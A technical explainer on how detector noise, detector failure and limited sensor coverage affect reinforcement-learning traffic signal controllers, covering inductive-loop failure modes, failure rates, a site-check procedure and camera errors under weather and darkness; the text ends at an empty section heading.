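# Detector noise, detector failure and poor visibility in reinforcement-learning traffic signal control

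## What a learning signal controller sees of the road

In reinforcement-learning traffic signal control, a computer program learns by trial and error which streams of traffic should get a green light and for how long. The program gets its information about the road from detectors, which sense vehicles using wire loops in the pavement, cameras on poles, or radar units. Researchers have mostly trained and tested these programs in simulators, where this information is exact. On real streets it can be inaccurate or incomplete, because loops wear out, cameras misread wet roads, and some stretches have no detector.

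### Phases, green time and the older controllers

Each road into a junction splits into lanes for going straight on, left or right. Engineers group movements that don't conflict into phases, and all the movements in a phase get green at once. A four-way junction often has four phases: north–south straight on, north–south left turns, and the same pair for east–west. Between phases, the green lights turn yellow for a few seconds, and then every light is briefly red so that the junction can clear.

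A phase also has a minimum green, which the controller may not cut short regardless of traffic, partly for the sake of pedestrians. *FuzzyLight*, a controller that Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran on real streets, sets the minimum to the time a pedestrian needs to cross.

The oldest way to divide green time is fixed-time control, which repeats a set signal plan by the clock. Engineers calculate the plan from past traffic counts, and a city may run one plan all day or switch between several. Because fixed-time control uses no detector data, it cannot respond to unusual traffic, but detector faults do not affect it.

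Actuated control depends on detectors. A detector sends the controller a call, a message that a vehicle is present and wants green, and the controller responds by fixed rules. A call from a side street brings up that street's phase, each further vehicle extends the green by a few seconds, and the controller skips a phase that has no call. Detectors may cover a stop-bar zone at the stop line, an advance zone further upstream, or both. A false call, sent when no vehicle is present, wastes at least the minimum green plus the yellow and all-red that follow. A missed call, when the detector fails to report a waiting vehicle, can hold the driver at red for as long as the error lasts.

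Max-pressure control, which the engineer Pravin Varaiya published in 2013, needs a count of the cars in each queue, not just whether a car is present. It gives green to the phase with the largest difference between the queue upstream and the queue downstream. Suppose ten cars wait to go north and two are already queuing on the road beyond, while nine wait to go east with a clear road ahead. The pressures are 8 and 9, so east gets the green despite its shorter queue. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *FGLight* that the method assumes the downstream road can hold any number of cars, which real roads cannot.

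Learning signal controllers rely on four kinds of detector. An inductive loop is a coil of wire in the pavement whose electrical properties change when a vehicle's metal body is over it. Loops are cheap, accurate and unaffected by weather, but traffic and roadworks damage them. A camera with image-recognition software covers several lanes from one pole, and staff can redraw its detection zones without digging up the road, but it works less well at night and in bad weather. Radar measures the distance and speed of vehicles from their echoes and needs no light. Connected vehicles radio their own position and speed to the junction. This information is excellent but covers only the few cars that have the equipment.

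### One junction as a learning problem

At the four-way junction above, a program can choose every few seconds which phase gets green next. The state is the true traffic at that moment, in practice a short list of numbers such as eight queue lengths and the current phase. The action is the choice of phase. The reward is a score that arrives after each action, for instance minus the number of queuing cars, so a step that ends with 12 cars queuing scores −12. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In recent work it is usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the total reward over many simulated hours.

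Papers differ in what they use as the state, reward and action. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of the obstacles to using this research on real streets, gives shares from an earlier survey of 26 years of work. Queue length is the most common item in the state, at 38%, followed by the current phase (11%), the number of vehicles (10%), and the positions and speeds of vehicles (6% each). For the reward, 30% use queue lengths and 13% use delay. In 62% of the work the program picks the next phase and its duration, and in another 32% it adjusts a repeating cycle. Detectors have to measure almost everything on the state list except the phase. Queue length is among the harder items to measure, because a loop at the stop line registers that a car is there but not how many are behind it.

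The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. R gives the reward, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than early ones. The value of an action, its Q-value, obeys

Q(s, a) = E[ r(s, a, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

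where the average E runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. The best policy picks the action with the highest Q-value in every state. The second term is there because the greedy choice can be a bad one: clearing one queue now may jam the next junction a minute later.

Nobody can write down T for a real road, so the program learns from experience in a simulator. The most popular simulator is SUMO, an open-source program that moves each car individually. CityFlow, which researchers built for reinforcement learning, models traffic more simply and runs about 20 times faster. Both store the exact position and speed of every vehicle, so the learning program can look up queue lengths directly.

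Controllers trained this way do well in the same simulators. The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) runs a single simulated junction with real demand profiles. Under nominal conditions it cut average delay by 46.3% against fixed-time control and 34.4% against actuated control, with little variation over five random seeds. Gains of that size explain the interest in these controllers, but they were measured on simulated roads whose state the simulator knows completely.

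### When the policy gets o and not s

The Markov decision process assumes that the controller receives the true state s, but a street controller receives an observation o, which is whatever the detectors report about s. The partially observable Markov decision process, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O, b₀, γ), allows for this. Ω is the set of possible observations, O(o|s) is the probability of getting observation o when the true state is s, and b₀ is the controller's starting estimate of the state. If every state produced its own distinct observation with certainty, the model would reduce to an ordinary Markov decision process.

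Real detectors are imperfect, so different states can produce the same observation. For example, a left-turn lane reads as zero both when it is empty and when it holds one undetected motorcycle. A policy that maps the observation o directly to an action must treat both cases alike, however long it trains, and can at best learn a compromise weighted by how often each occurs. This is called state aliasing, and Chen and colleagues warn that it makes a learned policy generalize less well to new patterns of demand.

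Memory becomes useful too. In the fully observed problem the past adds nothing once s is known. In the partially observed one it adds a good deal, and the ideal controller keeps a belief b, a probability for every possible state, which it updates after each action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o|s′) · Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s), with the sum over all s.

The sum gives the predicted traffic state, and O(o|s′) corrects it using the detector readings. Exact updates take far too much computation for a real junction, so researchers use approximations. Chen and colleagues describe an early study with connected vehicles that added the phase duration to the policy's inputs. A long red is evidence that cars have arrived, even if none of them has reported its presence.

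The reward also differs between the simulator and the street. In a simulator, the training program computes the queue from the cars' true positions, so the policy is penalized even for cars its detectors miss. On the street, the controller has only detector readings to compute the queue from. If it kept learning after deployment, it would receive high rewards for a lane whose detector had stopped registering cars.

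### What "uncertainty in detection" covers

Chen and colleagues named four obstacles to putting learned controllers on real junctions, starting with "uncertainty in detection". The others were unreliable communication between junctions, compliance with signal rules together with the difficulty of interpreting a neural network, and the variety of road users, such as pedestrians and buses. Their case on detection rests largely on one figure from the same earlier survey, which found that 67% of papers named no data source for their inputs. Those papers assumed that queue lengths, vehicle counts or speeds would be available without saying what would measure them. Several other papers proposed camera images as the source, but trained on clean images of one toy junction drawn by SUMO.

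The phrase covers three different things, and they need different remedies.

Noise is intermittent error from a working detector, such as a missed call, a false call, a dropped call (one that ends while the vehicle is still waiting), or a count of seven for a queue of nine. Failure means the detector's output no longer depends on the traffic. A stuck-at-zero detector reports an empty lane whatever is there, and a stuck-on call continues after the vehicle has left. Limited coverage means that a detector, though working correctly, senses only part of the road. For example, a loop at the stop line cannot detect the tenth car back.

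Noise and failure should have different names because repeated readings can correct noise but not a stuck detector. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a car is waiting in a side lane, and the detector misses a waiting car one time in ten, independently at each reading, and never reports a car that isn't there. After one reading of "empty", the chance that a car is there falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 4%. After a second, it is about 0.4%, ignoring new arrivals. If the detector is instead stuck at zero, so that O(empty|s) = 1 for every s, its readings carry no information, and the chance stays at 30% and then rises as more cars arrive. A controller that still assumes the one-in-ten miss rate will become almost certain that the lane is empty even when a car is waiting.

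Fog falls between the two cases. The camera still works, but its errors last for hours and affect neighbouring lanes together, so a second reading helps much less than the independent model predicts. To handle any of these cases properly, the controller has to treat the detector's condition as part of the hidden state and estimate it along with the traffic.

Of these problems, the learning literature has treated limited coverage most often, but its vocabulary can mislead. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, describe their controllers as working under partial observability, meaning that each one receives the state of its own junction and its neighbours but not of the whole network. The data it does receive are exact. The term "partially observable" in an abstract therefore doesn't show whether a controller can tolerate a broken loop detector.

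Chen and colleagues note that agencies set up their detectors differently, with detection zones of different lengths behind the stop line and different reporting intervals. The same traffic can therefore produce different observations at two junctions, even when neither has a faulty detector.

### Learned controllers on real streets

Reinforcement learning was already controlling live traffic signals when the 2022 review also stated that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had ever deployed such a controller. Vivacity Labs launched an AI signal system in Greater Manchester in early 2020, and by September it was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford, as Traffic Technology Today (2020) reported. The company's own account, in Highways News' *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals*, describes reinforcement learning in a simulation calibrated with data from the company's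 sensors, followed by live control using the same sensors. One program went on to run five junctions together. At another junction, the system worked from 7am to 7pm without constant human monitoring, with alerts for system and performance problems.

The results are respectable but vary with the comparison. The company reported journey times about 30% shorter on key routes. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public programme that later piloted the system, reports a 23% reduction at one Salford junction in 2021, after trials at 15 junctions over four years. In Cambridge, the system only matched MOVA, the established British controller for single junctions, on vehicle congestion, but the programme credits it with significant benefits for walking and cycling.

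Li and colleagues later ran their controller for three months at 22 junctions in two Chinese cities. A fixed rule picks the phase, and the learned part sets only the length of the green. They believed theirs was the first deployment, which the Manchester trials contradict. Before the controller went live, the city authorities required them to show that it could withstand noisy data. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic-R1*, report that a small language model, trained partly by reinforcement learning in a simulator, manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day and has shortened average queues by over 5%. They still write that field deployment "remains rare". Fang and Sadeh, in *Alleviating Traffic Congestion*, their final report to the US Department of Transportation, repeat the review's "never" but elsewhere say "not widely deployed", which is fairer.

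Much of the AI that controls traffic signals on real streets uses methods other than reinforcement learning. The system that went live in San Anselmo, California, in August 2025 runs fast traffic simulations up to ten times a second and picks the best of the allowed timings, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026). This is a search method, and the department does not describe it as reinforcement learning.

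Beijing is the largest recent case and the hardest to classify. In June 2026 the Beijing Daily (北京日报) reported in *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026) that AI was controlling signals at 19 junctions in Haidian district. Cameras and other roadside sensors feed a three-dimensional model of the traffic, and a large AI model works out about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds. Average speed rose by about 21% at 13 of the junctions. By late August a second system was running 62 junctions in Chaoyang district on navigation-app data and roadside video. The newspaper reported in *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) that delay at the main junctions had fallen by more than 15% on average. The reports do not say that either system uses reinforcement learning, so neither is evidence that learned policies work on the street.

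The Beijing systems also depend on detectors. A comment piece in the Beijing News (新京报), *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), praised the Chaoyang system and called for a proper plan for people to take over, and for a quick return to conventional control, when equipment fails, the network drops or the weather turns extreme.

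## Checking pavement loops for wear and failure

A learning controller installed at an existing junction will often have to work with the loops already in the pavement. In a 2023 survey reported in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS Technologies at Signalized Intersections* (2025), a large majority of both state highway districts and local agencies with traffic signals used loops. Loops mostly fail through slow physical damage, such as a crack that lets water in or a joint that corrodes. The data the controller then receives depends partly on the equipment in the roadside cabinet, so the same broken wire can make a lane appear permanently empty at one junction and permanently occupied at another.

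### How a loop registers a car

To install a loop, a crew saws a slot into the road surface and lays one or more turns of insulated wire in it. The most common loop is a 6-foot (1.8 m) square in a 12-foot lane. At the stop line, many agencies use rectangles 20 to 80 feet long. A lead-in cable connects the wire to an electronics unit in the cabinet.

The unit sends an alternating current through the wire, creating a changing magnetic field around the loop. When a car drives over the loop, this field induces small circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the car's metal. The eddy currents produce a magnetic field that opposes the loop's own. This lowers the loop's inductance, which is the amount of magnetic field it builds up for a given current.

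The electronics unit notices the fall as a change in frequency. The loop and a capacitor form a circuit that oscillates at

f = 1 / (2π√(LC)),

where L is the inductance and C the capacitance. Because L sits under a square root, a small percentage fall in L raises f by about half that percentage. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006) gives this relation for technicians to use at the roadside, and it holds for inductance changes of up to about 10%. Suppose a loop oscillates at 50 kHz and a car lowers its inductance by 2%. The frequency rises by 1%, or 500 Hz. If a motorcycle lowers the inductance by only 0.1%, the rise is 25 Hz.

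A technician sets the detector unit's sensitivity, which determines the smallest shift in the loop's signal that counts as a vehicle. If the sensitivity is too low, a motorcycle can wait at a red light without triggering a call for green. If it is too high, a car in the next lane can set off the loop. Trucks that ride high off the ground, such as logging trucks, are also hard to detect.

Loops keep working in darkness, fog and rain because none of these changes the car's metal or the magnetic field. The National Academies' *Leveraging Existing Traffic Signal Assets to Obtain Quality Traffic Counts* (2025), a guide for American highway agencies, lists some exceptions. Changes in temperature and moisture make the loop's frequency drift. Technicians had to retune older units by hand, but newer ones adjust automatically. Lying snow can reduce accuracy, and drivers who stray from their lane may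 miss the loop. Weather has a larger effect on the pavement around the wire.

### How loops break

The most detailed evidence on why loops fail dates from the 1980s, when American states had so many failed loops that several of them investigated. New York's engineers examined hundreds, and Bikowitz and Ross (1985), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Inductive Loop Traffic Detectors*, blamed poor installation, inadequate sealant and broken wire. The Federal Highway Administration reports that 340 of these loops all finally failed because the wire broke or made electrical contact with the ground. About 40% had exposed wire, about 20% had visibly broken wire, and nearly 60% had lost some or all of the sealant that fills the slot.

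Once sealant comes away from the sides of the slot, water and grit get in. Grit pierces the insulation, and water then connects the bare wire to the ground. When the water freezes and thaws, it moves the wire and rubs away more insulation. Sometimes the wire floats up before the sealant sets, and traffic wears the wire away from above. Cracked or rutted pavement strains the wire until it snaps. About half the failed loops in asphalt had visible cracking around them, compared with roughly a fifth of those in plain concrete, where the movement of whole slabs pulls at the wire instead.

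Surveys elsewhere ranked the causes differently. Agencies in Washington State put cracked pavement first and utility crews cutting through the wire second. In Minnesota, many failures occurred in the pull box, a small roadside chamber where the loop wire meets the lead-in cable, because the splices there had corroded or let in moisture. Theft is another cause, and California's highway department was considering aluminium wire to deter people from stealing the copper (Caltrans, 2014).

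Poor installation causes much of this damage. Contractors, often chosen as the lowest bidders, do most of the work, and a nick in the insulation may not cause trouble until after their responsibility has ended. Minnesota's own repair crews skipped the layer of sealant beneath the wire that the state required of contractors. Alaska encased all its loop wire in plastic pipe and reported no loop failures, despite its winters. This result comes from a questionnaire, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that better protection for the wire can prevent much of the damage.

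### What the controller receives

The table matches faults to their symptoms, mostly from the Federal Highway Administration's troubleshooting advice.

| Fault | What the controller receives |
|---|---|
| Wire broken by cracks, rutting or trenching, with an older electronics unit | No call (stuck-at-zero) |
| The same break, with a newer unit | Constant call (stuck-on) |
| Broken wire whose ends touch again as the pavement shifts | Intermittent calls |
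| Lost sealant, worn insulation or a wet splice, giving low resistance to ground | False calls and drift; sometimes a call that locks on after a vehicle passes |
| Corroded splice or loose terminal, giving high resistance along the wire | False calls and drift, worse with humidity, temperature changes and vibration |
| Too few turns of wire, turns shorted together, or steel mesh beneath the loop | Missed calls, especially for small vehicles |
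| Crosstalk: two loops with similar frequencies and electrically coupled wiring | False calls on an empty road, or a call that locks on after a real vehicle |
| Splashover: a loop too near the lane line, or a long loop at high sensitivity | False calls from vehicles in the next lane |
| Pulse breakup: a vehicle's signal splits into pieces | One vehicle counted as two or more |
| Closely spaced cars over a long stop-line loop | Several vehicles counted as one |

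Some early detector units sent no call when a wire broke, so the signal could skip the phase and leave drivers waiting. Manufacturers later changed the design, and newer units send a continuous call, which wastes green time but doesn't leave drivers stranded. If a controller is trained only on failed lanes that read zero, its training doesn't cover a broken wire at a junction with newer units.

Splashover affects a learning controller more than an actuated one. If two neighbouring lanes share a phase, a false call from the second lane usually makes no difference to an actuated controller, which only has to detect that someone is waiting. The same false call inflates the count used by a policy that chooses phases by the number of cars in each lane. Researchers working for Caltrans wrote algorithms for splashover and pulse breakup because both are hard to diagnose in the field.

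A loop can miscount even when it is electrically sound. When the National Academies' researchers checked loop counts at junctions, the average error ranged from 4.0% to 45.5%, depending mainly on installation, maintenance and calibration. In stop-and-go traffic, cars close together register as one, so counts can be accurate at quiet times but too low at the peak, when accuracy matters most for signal control. Stop-line loops are more prone to this than loops further upstream, and they can also detect cars turning left out of the cross street. Some agencies save cable by wiring loops from several lanes into one channel, which prevents the controller from identifying the lane a car is in.

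### How often loops fail

Agencies report loop failure either as the share of loops out of order at a given moment or as the number of new failures in a year. An agency that repairs loops quickly can have few out of order at any moment even if many fail each year.

In New York, a quarter of signal loops were out of order at any time, and a loop ran for only two years on average without maintenance. These figures imply that a broken loop stayed broken for about eight months, since a loop that works for 24 months and is then broken for 8 is out of order 25% of the time. If repairs had taken two weeks, the same loops would have been out of order only about 2% of the time.

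Much of the later evidence comes from freeways. *Health of California's Loop Detector System* (Rajagopal and Varaiya, 2007) tracked loops in three Californian districts for 27 months. The most recent measured figure for junctions comes from Miami-Dade County, Florida (Battin, 2023, *11% of county's vital traffic-controlling loops broken*). The table lists these alongside earlier figures.

| Place and date | Roads | Finding | Source |
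|---|---|---|---|
| New York State, 1980 | Signalized junctions | About 25% of 15,000 loops out of order | Bikowitz and Ross |
| Chicago, 1988 | Road type not given | At most 5% of over 18,000 loops out of order | Federal Highway Administration |
| San Francisco Bay Area, late 2005 | Freeways | 40% failed on a given day | Rajagopal and Varaiya |
| Los Angeles and Ventura, late 2005 | Freeways | 35% failed on a given day | Rajagopal and Varaiya |
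| San Diego and Imperial, late 2005 | Freeways | 5% failed on a given day | Rajagopal and Varaiya |
| Miami-Dade County, 2023 | Signalized junctions | 11% of signals with loops broken | Battin |
| 23 cities in Washington State, 1980s | City roads | 4.1% of loops failed per year, on average | Federal Highway Administration |
| Nine other states, 1980s | State agencies' roads | 11.3% of loops failed per year, on average | Federal Highway Administration |
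| Houston, 1989–1998 | Signalized junctions | 42 to 341 failures per year at 600 to 1,000 junctions | Federal Highway Administration |

The Federal Highway Administration's *Sensor-Installation Techniques* reports even higher yearly rates, 24% in one Minnesota district and 29% in Cincinnati. Rates in the sun-belt states were about the same, but the causes were different.

Reported failure rates vary partly because some agencies check their loops more closely than others. Many agencies in the Washington survey had no exact records and gave estimates. The cities surveyed mostly learned of broken loops from the public, the police or other agencies, while the state's own districts inspected each installation 12 times a year. An agency that waits for complaints will miss faults that drivers don't notice, so its reported rate will be too low. The Houston figures also leave out undiscovered failures.

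Illinois inspected and monitored every loop in its Chicago system and needed to cut only about 35 replacements a year, or roughly one loop in 500. A 5% outage would be 900 loops. If outages came anywhere near that limit, crews must have fixed most of them without cutting a new loop, or left them waiting for repair.

In California, the districts differed largely in how many loops had failed permanently. In the Bay Area, 24% of loops never worked during the 27 months, compared with 16% around Los Angeles and 3% around San Diego. Rajagopal and Varaiya thought the likely reason was a history of good maintenance in San Diego and neglect elsewhere, but their data could not establish this. On one Bay Area freeway with heavy truck traffic, the outer lanes, which trucks use most, had the most dead loops.

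The Californian figures also include failures unrelated to the wire. The state's computer was meant to receive a reading from every loop every 30 seconds, so a bad telephone or wireless link could make a working loop look failed. Most loops in the study failed and recovered repeatedly, which a loop with a snapped wire would rarely do. By the strict count, no Bay Area loop worked throughout 2006. When Rajagopal and Varaiya treated days with too few readings as communication faults, the share of loops that worked all year rose from 0 to 40% in the Bay Area and from 44% to 79% in San Diego.

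Freeway detector failure rates can include communication failures, which matters when applying them to a junction, where the lead-in cable runs directly to the cabinet. A controller in that cabinet keeps receiving detector calls when the link to the traffic centre goes down. A learning policy that runs on a distant server loses those calls, so it is exposed to communication failures as well. Radar detectors are also vulnerable to these failures. *Choosing models for network-wide freeway speed estimation and forecasting* (2026) reports that on the freeways of Dallas–Fort Worth in September 2022, the median road section with radar reported data in 85% of hours, and that on one day a system-wide outage left only 5% of these sections reporting.

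The Californian rates may also be too low, because the daily tests checked whether readings arrived and looked plausible, not whether they matched the traffic. A loop that consistently missed one car in five could pass.

Recent publications contain little about how many junction loops are broken. The National Academies' 2025 guide measures counting accuracy rather than failure. *Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures* (2026), also from the National Academies, reports Georgia's target of keeping 95% of detection at its signals working at all times. Maryland told the same researchers that it had difficulty keeping detection reliable. FDOT's *Quarterly Performance Measures Report* (2025) puts the availability of roadside equipment in Central Florida at 86%, against a goal of 96%, but that figure covers every kind of device. Miami-Dade's 11% is a share of signals rather than loops, and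 those signals affected almost a quarter of the traffic through the county's junctions.

Even if loops met Georgia's target, many junctions would have a fault. Suppose a junction has eight lanes with two loops in each, one at the stop line and one upstream. If each of the 16 loops works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 16 work at once only 44% of the time (0.95^16). Real faults cluster, because one trench or resurfacing job can destroy several loops, so somewhat fewer junctions would have a fault. A city installing learning controllers should still expect broken detectors at many of its junctions on any given day.

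### What to check at a site, in order

The sequence below builds on the Federal Highway Administration's test procedure, with additions for a controller that needs counts as well as calls.

1. **Look at the loop's history before driving out.** Rajagopal and Varaiya criticized California for choosing which loops to visit from a single day's data, since so many recovered by themselves. Several weeks of readings are a better guide, and later sections cover software that flags bad loops. Ask also what has changed. The National Academies recommend rechecking loops after resurfacing, new electronics, altered lanes, flooding or a freeze and thaw.

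2. **Inspect the pavement.** Look for cracks, potholes, missing sealant, wire near the surface and the patch left by a utility trench. The Federal Highway Administration advises doing this every six months. If only the sealant has gone, a crew can clean and refill the slot. If the wire is exposed, the crew should cut a new loop 6 inches away from the old one and sever the old wire in at least two places.

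3. **Check the cabinet.** Confirm that the unit has power and that no wire has come loose. For a learning controller, write down which loops share a channel and what the unit sends when a loop breaks. Note any delay setting too. Some agencies make the unit ignore a vehicle until it has stayed for about five seconds, to avoid calls from passing cars in the next lane, and a simulator without that delay will train the policy on readings it will never get.

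4. **Swap the electronics unit for one known to work.** If the fault remains, put the original back and suspect the wiring. If it disappears, the unit may be to blame, but so may crosstalk, because even an identical model has slightly different capacitors and can shift the frequency enough to hide the problem for a while. California's procedure treats loops as likely to interfere if their cables share a conduit and their frequencies are less than 2 kHz apart. The usual cure is to ground the cable shields in the cabinet. If that fails, the technician sets the frequencies further apart.

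5. **Measure the wiring.** The resistance between loop and ground should be at least 100 million ohms; a much lower value points to damaged insulation or a wet splice. The resistance along the wire should match its length and thickness, and a high value suggests a corroded joint. From the frequency, inductance and resistance the technician works out the quality factor, Q = 2πfL/R, which falls as the circuit wastes more energy. It should be above 5. Caltrans ran a project from 2021 to 2024 to develop an inexpensive tool for diagnosing loops, as Caltrans' *Next Generation C1 Loop Detector Reader* (2025) describes.

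6. **Drive a vehicle over and beside the loop.** Passing slowly over it can reveal an intermittent fault. Stopping in the next lane tests for splashover, though several vehicles standing along a long loop would be a harsher test than one. For sensitivity, California's technicians place a shorted coil on the road that imitates a 100 cc motorcycle and watch whether the unit responds.

7. **Compare the loop's counts with a person's, at the busiest time.** A quiet-hour comparison can make a loop look accurate although it merges cars at the peak. If the counts are poor but the calls are sound, the loop may still serve an actuated controller.

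8. **Write down the cause and the repair, then check again after some days.** California's crews made 9,310 visits to suspect loops in about a year. Among loops that had never worked, they claimed to have fixed 9%, but of these only 40% in the Bay Area and 24% around Los Angeles worked for two or more days afterwards. Loops that crews had not claimed to fix improved by almost as much as those they had.

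## Measuring what cameras miss in rain, snow, fog and darkness

Many agencies are replacing loops with cameras, which cost less to install. Grossman, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Different Detection Technologies for Signalized Intersections in Minnesota*, priced detection for one T-junction at about $49,800 with loops and between $29,800 and $34,300 with cameras. Hennepin County, Minnesota, no longer uses loops at any of its 450 signals. Traffic does not wear cameras out, but their errors depend on light and weather, so an undamaged camera can send a controller good data at noon and poor data at dusk.

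### From picture to call

When technicians set up a camera, they draw detection zones on its picture of the road, usually one per lane at the stop line and sometimes more upstream. Software then checks many times a second whether a vehicle occupies each zone.

Older products mostly compare each zone with a stored picture of the empty road, called the background. In the textbook version, the software updates the background brightness B of every pixel with each new frame I:

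B(new) = (1 − α) · B(old) + α · I,

where α is a small number such as 0.01. A pixel has changed if I differs from B by more than a threshold, and the zone places a call when enough of its pixels have changed. The slow update lets the background follow the daylight as it brightens and fades.

The update also gradually blends a stationary car into the background. Suppose the road has a brightness of 100, a waiting car 180, and the threshold is 30. The difference starts at 80 and shrinks by 1% per frame, so it falls below 30 after 98 frames. At ten frames a second, the detector would stop detecting the car after about ten seconds. Designers can prevent this by freezing the background while a zone is occupied. But if the road changes during the freeze, for instance because tyres clear some snow, the zone may keep placing a call after the car has left.

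Background comparison responds to any change in brightness. Newer products instead use a neural network trained on many labelled pictures to recognise vehicles. In each frame, the network draws a box around each likely vehicle and gives it a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracking program then links the remaining boxes from frame to frame. It predicts where each vehicle should appear next and matches the prediction to the nearest new box, so it can keep track of a vehicle that the network misses for a few frames. The software places a call when a tracked vehicle is inside the zone. Following individual vehicles also lets the software count a queue, which many learned policies need.

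A neural network should produce fewer false calls than background comparison, because a patch of light or a shadow doesn't look much like a car. But it can't detect a car completely hidden by fog, a dirty lens or a truck, and it may do badly in conditions that were rare in its training images, such as snow at night.

### The Rantoul tests

In the mid-2000s, researchers compared three commercial video detection systems, Autoscope, Peek and Iteris, at a junction in Rantoul, Illinois. *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems, Volume 4* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2009) reports the results for rain, snow and fog. The three cameras hung side by side on a lighting arm 40 feet up, facing an approach with two left-turn lanes and one lane for through and right-turning traffic. Each lane had a loop at the stop line and another 250 feet upstream, and the manufacturers or their distributors set up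 camera zones at the same places.

A device recorded the state of every loop and camera zone 20 times a second. A program flagged the moments when a camera and a loop gave different readings, and the researchers watched the video of each one to decide which was wrong. They found no loop errors. The vendors adjusted their settings twice after seeing early results, so the figures show the products near their best. None of the test cameras controlled the signal.

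The table gives the range across the three systems, with all three lanes combined. False calls are a percentage of the camera's calls, and missed calls are a percentage of the loop's calls.

| Condition | False calls, stop line | False calls, upstream | Missed calls, stop line | Missed calls, upstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy noon, calm | 3.5–7.0% | 1.6–6.1% | 0% | 0.6–1.7% |
| Light fog, day | 7.5–10.0% | 4.0–7.5% | 0–0.8% | 0–0.4% |
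| Dense fog, day | 5.7–8.4% | 1.5–8.7% | 0–4.9% | 13.7–40.2% |
| Rain, day | 9.5–11.7% | 6.3–12.2% | 0% | 0–1.0% |
| Snow, day | 64.2–91.1% | 43.3–79.3% | 0–1.6% | 7.4–23.4% |
| Clear night, calm | 6.2–29.5% | 3.3–25.8% | 0–7.3% | 0.1–1.9% |
| Rain, night | 24.0–47.1% | 19.8–38.1% | 0–5.6% | 0.5–5.5% |
| Snow, night | 65.0–83.2% | 57.1–87.0% | 0–2.3% | 0–4.3% |

At the stop line, false calls were much more common than missed calls, and only Peek missed vehicles more than occasionally. Upstream, where vehicles look smaller, all three systems missed many vehicles in dense fog and daytime snow. Stuck-on and dropped calls were rarer. The highest stuck-on rate was 9.8% of calls, for Iteris in one left-turn lane on rainy nights.

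### What light and weather do to the image

Wet pavement reflects headlights into the neighbouring lane, and the software detects the moving patch of light as a vehicle. In daytime rain, this raised Autoscope's false calls at the stop line of the through lane from 1% to 18%. On rainy nights, Iteris's false-call rate in the same zone rose from 3.3% to 64.5%. Some headlights set off a zone two lanes away. When the signals facing the other direction changed, their reflection on the wet road also triggered false calls in the left-turn lanes.

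At night, a camera may pick up little of a car except its headlights. If a driver stops with the headlights beyond the stop line, the software can drop the call even though most of the car is still in the zone. Rhodes, Smaglik and Bullock (2006), in *Vendor Comparison of Video Detection Systems*, recorded many such cases in Indiana. They also found dark cars that the software never detected, probably because they were about as dark as the pavement.

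Low sun casts long shadows into other lanes and can shine straight into the lens. The Rantoul researchers tested five kinds of light, and *Changes in Video Detection Performance at Signalized Intersections under Different Illumination Conditions* (Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi, 2009) reports the worst results for any zone. At the stop line, false calls reached 31% at dawn, 51% at dusk and 35% at night, and one system missed up to 29% of vehicles in one zone. Upstream, sunny mornings were worst, with up to 53% false calls and, in one system, 18% missed vehicles.

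Even at cloudy noon, when the light was best, false calls reached 18% and 21% in the two zones in the outer left-turn lane, though they stayed below 4% in the other four zones, according to Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi (2009), in *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems, Volume 2*. Tall vehicles turning from the lane beside it overlapped the two zones in the camera image, and one truck could set off several false calls.

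Fog reduces the contrast between a vehicle and the road. In light fog, cameras missed fewer vehicles upstream than at cloudy noon, because drivers had switched on their headlights. In dense fog, Peek missed 40% of vehicles upstream and 14% at the stop line of the through lane. Iteris and Autoscope missed none at the stop line, partly because both are designed to place a constant call when contrast is too low. These constant calls also make their false-call rates in dense fog misleadingly low, since one call held for half an hour counts only once.

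Snow produced the most false calls. Tyres left dark tracks on the white road, and when wind shook the camera, the edges of the tracks moved in and out of the zones. The same shaking broke one vehicle's call into several. In nine hours of daytime snow, 553 vehicles crossed the stop-line loops, and Peek placed 7,998 calls. At night, a partly covered road caused more errors than a fully covered one.

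Medina, Benekohal and Chitturi (2009) found in *Evaluation of Video Detection Systems, Volume 3* that wind alone did little harm in cloudy weather. It raised false calls at the stop line by 22 to 39 percentage points when there were long shadows on the road, and by 5 to 53 points at night. When wind moves the camera, stationary edges such as shadows and lane markings appear to move in the image.

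Snow, rain or dirt on the lens causes longer failures. In Minnesota, Grossman and colleagues found that these failures often last until a crew cleans the camera. Hennepin County's staff told them that heated lenses are "absolutely necessary". The county pays $188,000 to $218,000 a year to clean lenses, or about $420 to $480 per junction. St Paul cleans its cameras every year, and again after big winter storms where needed.

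Finally, vehicles hide one another. If a camera is mounted at height h, a vehicle of height v at distance d hides a stretch of road behind it of length

d · v / (h − v).

A camera mounted 40 feet up cannot see the 14 feet of road behind a 5-foot-tall car 100 feet away, or the 48 feet behind a 13-foot-tall truck at the same distance. At 250 feet, the truck hides 120 feet of road, enough for several cars. Queuing cars may stand only 8 feet apart, so beyond about 56 feet the camera records no road between them. Software that compares the image with an empty road then merges the cars into one shape, while a neural network may still pick out the separate roofs. In Indiana, a cross-street truck passing between the camera and a waiting car sometimes made the software drop the car's call for a green light.

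### Indiana's advice against cameras

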